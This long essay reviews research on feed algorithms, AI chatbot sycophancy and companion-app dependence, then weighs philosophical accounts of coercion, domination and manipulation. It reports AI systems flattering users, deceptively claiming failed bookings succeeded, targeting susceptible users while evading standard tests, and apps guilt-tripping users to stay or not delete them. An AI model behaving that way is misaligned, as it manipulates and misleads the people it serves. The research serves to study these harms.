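During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested whether ranking makes people angrier at their political opponents. They replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for up to three months. Those users used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Other experiments in the same project removed reshared posts, showed people less from sources that agreed with them, or removed political advertisements, and also found no effect on polarization.

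These results are good evidence against the claim that a feed can quickly transform people's political views. They are weaker evidence on whether feeds serve their users, because someone can waste an hour on posts she dislikes without changing her vote. Switching an algorithm off may also come too late to undo its earlier effects.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this second possibility by switching the algorithm both on and off. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one became:

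- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account.

People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't change. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Switching in either direction didn't affect which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives. All three shifts occurred among the 24 per cent of users who had been on the chronological feed although it wasn't the default, and these users may respond differently from everyone else.

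Researchers have also improved feeds without the companies' help. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show people fewer hostile political posts on X. After ten days, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other had shrunk by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried five new rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. One ranking promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insulting ones, and another added news from reliable outlets. On average, the new rankings reduced the gap by 1.5 points, while in America it has been growing by about 0.6 points a year.

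The companies would have lost little by making such changes. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X, so X's own ranking wasn't the best available at holding attention, at least on desktop computers. But users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Users may therefore like a feed less even if it is better for society, which makes it hard to defend such a feed by appealing to their own judgement.

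### Whether this counts as control

Engagement ranking fits the definition of reward-based control in one respect. It makes people more likely to open an app, stay on it and reply, which earns the company more from advertising. It isn't coercion by the baseline test, because nobody threatens a user who leaves. If the students who would pay to be rid of TikTok left on their own, they would lose their friends' company, which TikTok profits from but doesn't have to withhold.

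It is harder to say that anyone is steering people's politics. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) recounts that Twitter's own study of about 2 million users, done before Elon Musk bought the company, found that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used AI agents posing as users and found that X's algorithm showed left-leaning accounts 80 per cent more toxic content than a chronological feed did, but showed right-leaning accounts no more than the chronological feed did. An owner could have arranged this difference, but it could also result from a formula that rewards replies, if left-leaning users argue more with what they dislike, as Epstein and colleagues found.

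A government could deliberately use the same system to make posts harder to find. X's code already includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law. A democracy may have good reasons for such a rule, but an autocrat could have the company halve the score of any post about a strike. A post that would have scored 0.40 would then score 0.20 and appear below the gardening advice in Maria's feed. She could still find it by searching, so this would be friction in Roberts's sense, but she would have little reason to search while she enjoyed the rest of her feed.

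Everyone who watched the feed would still get its rewards, loyal or not. To reward loyalty, the government could show loyal posts to more people so that the posts got more likes. If Lindström and colleagues are right, the people who wrote them would then post again sooner. Nobody has tested this on political loyalty, and Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that a feed can shift people's views on current issues more easily than their attachment to a party. But that experiment lasted seven weeks, and a government could keep its ranking weights in place for years.

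### Data that only the platforms have

Outside researchers lack most of what they need to study feeds. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called an earlier release of X's code "redacted" and said nobody could use it for auditing, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release added the weights, but these are of limited use without the predictions they multiply, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that X had not released its training data or the final model.

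A useful dataset would follow a random sample of users and record, for each post, the predictions, its place in the feed, what the user did, and whether she was glad to have seen it. X could collect this fairly easily. Its code already reserves a place in the feed for surveys and can withhold a random share of posts for experiments, though the default share is zero.

The company would then have to run different feeds for long enough to let habits change. It could give people an engagement feed, a chronological feed and one based on their survey answers for three months each, in random order, and then ask them to choose one for the following year. Friends should get the same feed at the same time, because a person's experience depends on what their friends are using. If people spent the most time on the engagement feed but chose another one for the year, that would be strong evidence that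 the engagement feed works against their judgement. Critics would have to justify taking it away if people still chose it after trying all three.

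## Whether AI assistants and companions reward people into dependence

A chatbot writes each reply for the person who reads it, whereas a social media feed can only choose among things other people have posted. The chatbot can take a user's side in a quarrel, praise their poem or ask how they slept. Companies train chatbots partly on whether people like the replies, which can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests. People may then keep coming back for the approval.

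### How training on approval produces flattery

A chatbot starts out as a language model, software that has learned to predict text. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline a common way of turning it into an assistant:

1. People compare answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. The company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
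3. The assistant writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose Maria skips a friend's birthday dinner after a quarrel and asks a chatbot whether she was right to. One reply says she was, and another asks how her friend might have felt. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the flattering reply. In the usual formula, the share who prefer one reply to another is 1/(1+e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between the replies' scores. A 60 per cent preference gives a difference of about 0.41.

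Training pushes the chatbot towards whichever reply scores higher, so without any restraint it would flatter Maria every time. Companies usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If the chatbot gave each of the two replies half the time before training, and training works perfectly, the odds of the flattering reply become e^(*d*/β) to one, where *d* is the gap between the replies' scores. With β at 1, the chatbot flatters her 60 per cent of the time. Weakening the penalty to 0.1 raises that to 98 per cent. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the chatbot to flatter her almost every time.

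Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, point out that companies commonly ask raters which answer is more helpful, polite or empathetic, without giving them a reason to consider what would happen if the user acted on it. Other people the reply could affect, such as a friend of the user, don't get to rate it. But companies also train assistants to give correct answers and follow written rules, so how much an assistant flatters users depends on how much weight its training gives to raters' approval.

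### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

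A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage. It gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The company had trained the model partly on approval and then relied on approval to check the result, so the check was likely to miss sycophancy.

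This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from the effects of the other changes. Still, it is good evidence that a company can make a product more flattering without intending to, and that users' first reactions may not reveal the problem.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, extend the idea to relationships. They use "social reward hacking" to mean an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape what a user wants and perceives, in a way that earns short-term rewards but harms the user's long-term psychological well-being. The rewards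 might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people who know to guard against deliberate deception don't know to guard against a side effect.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a small, safety-trained model was trained further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Some of these users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Others asked it to book a ticket, but could not see that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the first group and telling the second that their bookings had gone through.

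Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so in a further test Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users susceptible in this way. The trained chatbot used cues in users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the susceptible users' harmful habits and gave sensible advice to the other 98 per cent. This is mathematically expected, since a chatbot that treats both groups alike loses approval from one of them.

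The fixes only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped inventing bookings but started trying to talk people out of their trips. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the changes.

The experiment used simulated users, and some of their descriptions strongly suggested that they were gullible, but the result held without that hint. It shows what this kind of training can do, and evidence from real products has since provided some support. OpenAI's account describes a milder version of the same problem. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave higher scores to answers that were more likely to distort a user's beliefs or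 decisions. Neither finding involves a released assistant picking out susceptible people, which would be hard to detect from average ratings.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common flattery was by comparing 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, so newer models may behave differently.

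They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| | People | Belief that they were in the right, with the approving reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
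| **Imagined dispute, varying the tone** | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| **Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author** | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| **Real dispute, live chat** | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Among participants who wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those told they were wrong apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those told they were right. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated the approving chatbot's answers more highly, and in the live chat they were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

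These figures probably overstate the effect of flattery. In the live chat, the experimenters had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so its harsh criticism may have widened the gap by making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison. Some participants may also have been right about their real disputes, in which case apologizing would not have been an improvement. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, and a friend's reaction the next day might undo the chatbot's influence.

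Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans had no chatbot, one that took their side, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, mostly about something unwise they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

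People generally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who had the sycophantic chatbot than among those who had the neutral one. The sycophantic group felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they spent as much time with other people as before, and they were no less humble about their own opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people come to find others less satisfying when a chatbot makes understanding look effortless.

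A difference of 0.19 points is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another team should try to replicate the result. The effect was no worse among people with weak social ties, which suggests that it isn't confined to an obviously vulnerable minority. Three weeks is too short to show whether the difference would grow or fade.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three kinds without labels and choose one to continue with. About 55 per cent chose the sycophantic chatbot. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was the most useful. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. So people could often tell the difference between comfort and a second opinion, and a narrow majority wanted comfort after three short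 exchanges, though it isn't known what they would have chosen after three weeks.

### Company and loneliness

Some people use chatbots mainly for company. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review of research on this use, describes interviews in which some users of Replika, a companion app, said it gave them emotional support and made them feel understood. Others treated the relationship as a game or as a way to reflect on themselves. Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that companions can relieve loneliness and may have helped some users through suicidal thoughts. Someone with nobody to call at night may be much better off with a chatbot, even one that praises them too much.

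OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the effect of regular chatbot use on loneliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

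By the end of the trial, people were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who talked to ChatGPT longest each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, and a bad month might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

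The random assignment gives firmer results. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. These results suggest that more humanlike or more intimate chatbots are not always more addictive.

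Most participants had little chance to become dependent. They averaged just over five minutes a day, and about 70 per cent had never used a companion app. After the first week, they scored an average of 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. The greatest concern is people who spend hours a day with a companion they chose, and researchers cannot ethically assign anyone to do that.

Kirk and other researchers later tested repeated exposure more directly in randomised trials with about 3,500 people, varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. People liked the moderately relationship-seeking versions best and grew most attached to them, but regular use did not detectably improve their psychological and social health.

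Companion apps may also use unpleasant means to keep people talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had software chat briefly with six companion apps and then say goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each app. More than a third of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving. Some hinted at something the user would miss, some suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and some ignored the goodbye. In follow-up experiments with people, such replies prolonged conversations mainly by making users curious or angry, and enjoyment had little effect. Hinting at something exciting offers a reward, but making someone feel guilty for leaving is closer to the social sanctions that groups use against members who disobey.

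### What happens in ordinary use

Experimenters tell participants what to talk about, so experiments can't show how often dependence arises in everyday life. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used the company's software to classify 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users, meaning distort their beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values.

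Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

Many of these users asked Claude to say who was right in a quarrel, or to write a message to a partner word for word. Some sent the message and came back upset, writing things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. About one conversation in 5,500 showed clear signs that a user had acted against their values. The true figure could be higher, because a person who regrets a message may not return to tell Claude. Most users who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret and went on believing it.

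Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. If a company trained on those ratings, it would get more such conversations. They became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether this was because of a change in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of people who leave ratings.

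Users often rate a response before they know its consequences, so a thumbs-up for a message to an ex-partner shows only that the message looked good before anyone replied. On the other hand, a person who asks for a script may simply write badly, and delegating the task may serve her values well. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself. Their software classified conversations by their possible effects, usually without information about the actual effects.

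### Dependence and obedience

Someone can depend on a chatbot without obeying anybody. Compton and Nagendran describe sycophancy as "noncontingent" approval, meaning that users get it whatever they do. In Skinner's terms, praise that follows every kind of behaviour can't strengthen one kind over another, only what all the occasions have in common, which is talking to the chatbot. A company can profit from that habit, but it gives a ruler no more control over what people do elsewhere than the "feelies" in Huxley's *Brave New World* would.

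Compton and Nagendran worry that constant approval from chatbots will teach teenagers little about how their words affect other people. They want chatbots to respond differently to good and bad behaviour, for instance by praising an apology that names the harm and questioning one that makes excuses. This would probably make chatbots better teachers, but it would also make them more useful for social control, because a government could have a companion respond warmly when a user praised an official policy and coldly when she complained about it.

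There is some evidence that attachment can influence what people do. Companion apps use it to delay goodbyes, and Kirk and colleagues report that Replika's chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Human swindlers who pretended to be in love took £94.7 million from British victims in a year, according to police figures cited by Kirk and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues report that a few Claude users called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of these conversations were role-play. People who send chatbot-written messages also let the chatbot guide their conduct. But Claude wasn't pursuing a political or commercial aim in these conversations, and neither were the chatbots in the trials by Cheng, Ibrahim and Fang.

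Research on political persuasion by AI has mostly used single conversations. Kirk and colleagues think this could underestimate the influence of a companion someone has known for months, since people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. It could also overestimate that influence, because a user who values a companion for always agreeing with her may be annoyed when it starts to recommend things.

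Researchers could test whether attachment to an AI companion makes people more likely to follow its recommendations. For three months, some people would use a warm companion that remembers them, and others a plain assistant with the same knowledge. Each AI would then recommend one of two equally good charities, picked at random, and each person would decide where to send a small sum. The researchers would compare how often the two groups followed the recommendation. A third group would use a companion that became warmer only when they followed its suggestions, to test the effect of rewarding obedience separately from that of affection. The researchers could repeat the experiment with a local political question, provided they told everyone afterwards what they had done and checked whether the effect lasted.

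A controller could also take away a companion that users have become attached to. In 2023 Replika changed its rules on sexual content, and some users described the change in their companions as heartbreak. The company didn't ask users to do anything to get their old companions back. If it had offered to restore them for anyone who bought a subscription or signed a petition, the offer would have been a threat by Baldwin's definition, because users had come to expect the companions they already had.

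## Whether influence that people consent to can still be wrong

People who collect points, take a discount or talk to a companion app have usually agreed to it, and many are glad they did. Times Higher Education's *Strings Attached*, a review of the American political theorist Ruth Grant's book on incentives, starts with a sceptic who thinks there is nothing to discuss because an incentive is a trade that anyone can accept or refuse. This is a moral version of the defence of ordinary choice. It holds that an offer only adds an option and an adult is entitled to choose among her options, so an offer she gladly accepts doesn't wrong her.

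This conclusion applies only to the person who accepts. An official can gladly accept a bribe that wrongs the public. The conclusion also applies to each person separately, so it doesn't cover the students who would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok. The harder cases are those where the benefit and the harm both fall on one informed adult.

### Offers from someone who blocks the alternatives

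In Nozick's example, a slave gladly accepts an offer to skip a beating, but Nozick still considers the offer coercive because the owner has no right to beat him. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, agrees that the offer is coercive but gives a different reason. People argue over whether employers coerce workers because they think coercion would count against capitalism. If they had to settle everyone's rights before calling a wage offer coercive, calling it coercive would add nothing to the argument. Zimmerman instead argues that coercion is wrong, unless something outweighs it, because it restricts freedom by forcing people to choose in a situation they strongly want to avoid. An offer can therefore coerce someone even though she is better off accepting it, if the person making it is keeping her out of a better situation that she could otherwise have had.

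Zimmerman imagines an island with two factories. One factory owner kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach and offers him a miserable job the next day. The other owner finds the man before then and offers him an equally miserable job. Both owners save the man from starving and exploit him, but Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper's offer is coercive. He also discusses a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil rights, then returns them bit by bit to people who perform disagreeable tasks. Every transaction leaves the subject better off than the day before, and the dictator could truthfully say that he governs by reward.

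An editor sent Zimmerman a counterexample. A man steals a car and relies on it for years to earn his living, until the owner finds it and takes it back. The owner then offers to return it if the man does an unpleasant job. Like the kidnapper, the owner has removed the man from a situation he strongly prefers, but the owner was only recovering his own property. If owning the car makes the offer innocent, then rights matter after all. Zimmerman admits he isn't sure what to think. The same doubt arises when a company withdraws its own product and sells it back to people who rely on it.

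The factory owner who merely finds the man starving is also hard to criticise. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer found it puzzling how offering the job could be worse than walking past, if the owner is allowed to walk past and the man would rather have the job than starve. Perhaps the owner has a duty to help a starving man, and so was never free to set his own terms. But nobody has a similar duty to supply films or parking discounts. Unjust circumstances therefore count against a reward mainly when the controller helped create the need for it or already had a duty to meet that need.

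### Incentives as a use of power

Grant (2006), in *Ethics and Incentives*, argues that incentives are a form of power as well as a kind of trade. Like coercion and persuasion, they are a way for some people to get others to do what they want. In her view, anyone who uses power over others has to justify its purpose and its effects on them, and their agreement doesn't do that. She therefore judges incentives by the standards of purpose, voluntariness, and effect on the character of the people involved. An incentive can be voluntary and still fail the other two standards.

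In an interview with the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, Grant calls it a mistake to rank persuasion above bargaining and bargaining above coercion. Coercion can enforce just laws, fraud is a form of persuasion, and bribery and blackmail are bargains. In its review of the book, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, illustrates her point by comparing a homeowner who drives out an intruder at gunpoint with a young man who charms a rich widow out of her money. If Grant is right, a government doesn't necessarily treat its citizens better when it replaces threats with rewards.

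Suppose the city with the heating discount pays €20 to anyone who reports a neighbour for organising a petition. Residents take the money freely, but the purpose is illegitimate. If the city instead pays €20 for each visit to a lonely neighbour, the purpose is good, but visitors may start to think of the neighbour as a source of income. Grant's case studies include paying children to learn, which might lead them to think that learning isn't worth doing for its own sake.

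One objection to the standard of character is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with adults for their own good. Most jobs change people's character, and a resident could fairly say that hers is none of the city's business. Grant also considers the character of whoever makes the offer, which partly answers the objection. An official who can buy cooperation may stop explaining his policies, and citizens can object to that without judging one another. But if the only harm is to the character of a willing adult, it seems easier to call the incentive regrettable than to say that it wrongs her.

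### Living at someone else's discretion

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit objects to power that a person holds over others even if he never uses it. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the ancient Romans thought a slave with an indulgent master was still unfree. Pettit says that one person dominates another in a choice if he can interfere in it more or less at will. Interference means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Adding a reward isn't on his list of interferences. But an employer who could fire people for their political views dominates them even if he lets them say what they like.

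His argument for this, from the lecture handout Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, can be put as follows:

1. Nobody can make herself free just by flattering the person who has power over her.
2. If freedom required only that he leave her alone, she could make herself free by flattering him until he did.
3. So freedom also requires that he not be able to interfere whenever he likes.

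Pettit adapts this from the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that a prisoner can't become free by losing the desire to leave. Berlin concluded that for a person to be free, every option must be open, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit adds that these options must not stay open only because of someone else's goodwill.

Suppose a tenant's landlord is friendly and would never evict her for joining a protest. There is a 1 per cent chance that he turns hostile, in which case he would evict her with 90 per cent probability. Her overall risk of eviction if she protests is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent, so by Berlin's standard she is close to fully free. Pettit would count her as free only if the risk stayed low even when the landlord was hostile, and it would then be 90 per cent. Benefits that people depend on, such as the city's cheap heating, can give the provider this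 kind of power over them.

One objection to Pettit's view is that everyone could harm somebody. Pettit answers that domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. He adds that people need only enough security to look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere, and that social norms can provide some of this security.

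The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, thinks the more serious complaint is about being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, this inferiority exists only if the people involved register it, for instance when the weaker one submits, and only between individual human beings, so a company can't be a user's superior. Pettit thinks people can be dominated without knowing it, and that someone who finds out years later will recognise that she was in a bad position. His view fits dependence on companies and governments better, but he has to explain what a person loses if nobody ever uses the power over her and she never learns of it.

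### Hidden and careless influence

Someone who agrees to use an app may not have agreed to the way it influences her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, define manipulation as hidden influence. They argue that people are entitled to make up their own minds, and can take an influence into account only if they can notice it. Hidden influence takes part of the decision away from them, and they can't consent to what they don't know about. On this view, if a man is trying not to drink, friends who openly put a martini in front of him are tempting him rather than manipulating him. Friends who secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol are manipulating him, even though they steer him towards what he thinks best.

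Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, grants that defining manipulation as hidden influence solves a problem. When people can see an influence, it is hard to say what is wrong with it if they go along willingly, and it looks like coercion if they go along unwillingly. Without secrecy, then, manipulation doesn't seem to be a separate category.

Klenk gives several examples of manipulation that is not hidden. A father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. An employee openly encourages a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that he can beat her to a promotion. An expert in online advertising, who never planned to have children, sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She starts to have doubts about not having children, even though she knows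 exactly how the targeting works.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a salesman stops being a manipulator as soon as his customer notices what he is doing, even though his behavior hasn't changed. The definition might even suggest that victims are at fault for not noticing, or that governments should educate the public instead of restraining companies. Klenk therefore defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses his methods. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons for it. The father would have used guilt whether or not his daughter learned anything from it about the dangers of New York.

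By this definition, a company that keeps whichever message gets the most clicks is manipulating people even if it publishes its methods. But so are parents who distract a toddler with a biscuit, and planners who choose a nudge only because it works. Klenk accepts this and doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, so his definition needs a further theory of when it is wrong. Sunstein's definition already includes a judgement of that kind, because it counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Much then depends on what counts as sufficient, since people don't expect some influences, such as love songs, to make them deliberate.

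### Wants that the influence produced

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, uses the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to ask why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have adjusted to what people can get. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from grapes he no longer wants, even though he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them.

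Applied to consent, the argument is that people's approval helps to justify an arrangement only if it is some evidence that the arrangement benefits them or respects their will. If the arrangement would have produced their approval whether it was good or bad, their approval is little evidence that it does either. So consent does less to justify influence that produced it. The citizens in Huxley's novel are the extreme case. Elster's worry doesn't apply to someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy what she has, as a Stoic might, because she has chosen the change.

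Harry Frankfurt offered a different test in a 1971 essay on free will. People have desires about their own desires. One drug addict wishes he didn't have his craving, while another is content to have it. Frankfurt thought that someone has free will when the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on. This explains what is wrong when a person opens a feed every night and wishes she didn't want to, but it gives no reason to object when she is happy to want it.

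Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, argues that Frankfurt's influential essay creates new dilemmas. A familiar one is a regress, in which a desire needs approval from a higher desire, which seems to need approval in turn. If the higher desire doesn't need approval, it isn't clear why it has special authority. A controller who can shape people's desires can perhaps also shape which desires they want to have.

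The strongest objection to discounting consent when someone else has shaped the preferences behind it is that all upbringing shapes preferences. Parents reward, scold and set examples long before their children can consent. If a preference didn't count because someone else had caused it, nobody's preferences would count, and a government could use that as an excuse to ignore everyone's wishes.

So the cause of a preference can't disqualify it alone, but the way that cause works might. The philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether a person would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. Influences also differ in how they affect her ability to change her mind. Good parents teach children to argue with them, and lose power as the children grow up. A company that earns more as customers become more attached has less reason to encourage such independence. Neither test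 is perfect, because a thorough enough influence could make people approve of how it worked. But both tests allow consent to count by degrees, so a critic can treat a happy person's choice as only partly her own.

### The man who prefers his companion app

Jonas, an invented user, is 52, divorced and lonely. Two years ago he began paying €15 a month for a companion app, and he now talks to it for three hours every evening. He has stopped seeing his friends, who took more effort. He is happier than he was and says he wants to go on like this. The company keeps whichever version of the app holds users longest. It discloses this in its terms of service, which Jonas hasn't read.

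| Objection | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked alternatives** (Zimmerman) | No coercion, since the company didn't make him lonely | The companion talked him out of seeing his friends |
| **Illegitimate power** (Grant) | Doubtful, if he is losing patience with other people | He treats people as well as ever, or better |
| **Domination** (Pettit) | He depends on the company's discretion, though perhaps not for a basic liberty | He gains a legal right to keep his companion on fair terms |
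| **Hidden influence** (Susser and colleagues) | Probably manipulation, because he doesn't know how the company chooses its methods | He finds out and carries on |
| **Careless influence** (Klenk) | Manipulation, whether he knows or not | The company starts to care whether its replies show him good reasons |
| **Adapted wants** (Elster) | His contentment proves little if he went off his friends because they seemed out of reach | He sees them again for a few months and still prefers the app |
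| **Endorsed wants** (Frankfurt) | No complaint | He starts to wish he didn't want it |

Several of these verdicts depend on why Jonas stopped seeing his friends. If they moved away and the app filled the gap, the company has taken nothing from him. If he decided after thought that he likes solitude, he resembles the Stoic more than the fox. But if the companion sulked whenever he went out, and the company kept that behaviour because it raised usage, then the company helped remove the alternative that makes his choice look free. Zimmerman might also ask whether the company intended this. He thinks a prosecutor coerces a defendant if he brings a heavy charge he can't prove just to frighten the defendant into a deal, but not if he brings a charge he can prove and only later thinks of a deal.

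The companion doesn't dominate Jonas just because he is fond of it. Pettit allows that a person may have good reason to defer to someone whose affection she wants without being dominated by them. But the company could dominate Jonas, because it can alter the companion, as Replika did, or demand something more for leaving it unchanged. Such a demand can be a threat even if the company never owed Jonas a companion. Nozick imagined a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands that the addict also do something disagreeable. Nozick called this a threat because the addict prefers the usual arrangement, even though the dealer had no duty to supply the drug.

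*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a long study mostly by Google researchers, proposes that relationships with AI assistants should benefit people, preserve their autonomy and not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". Jonas says his relationship benefits him. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on what makes an entanglement unwarranted, which the philosophers disagree about.

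A defender of choice would say that these criticisms are condescending to Jonas, who knows how lonely he was before. That is a strong reason not to take the app away from him, but a weaker defence of the company, because someone can criticise how a business treats its customers without restricting the customers. Zimmerman, Pettit and Klenk mainly ask what the company does or could do, so they don't need to claim that Jonas is wrong about his own happiness. Grant's standard of character and Elster's doubts about adapted wants require a judgement about Jonas himself, so they are more open to the charge of paternalism.

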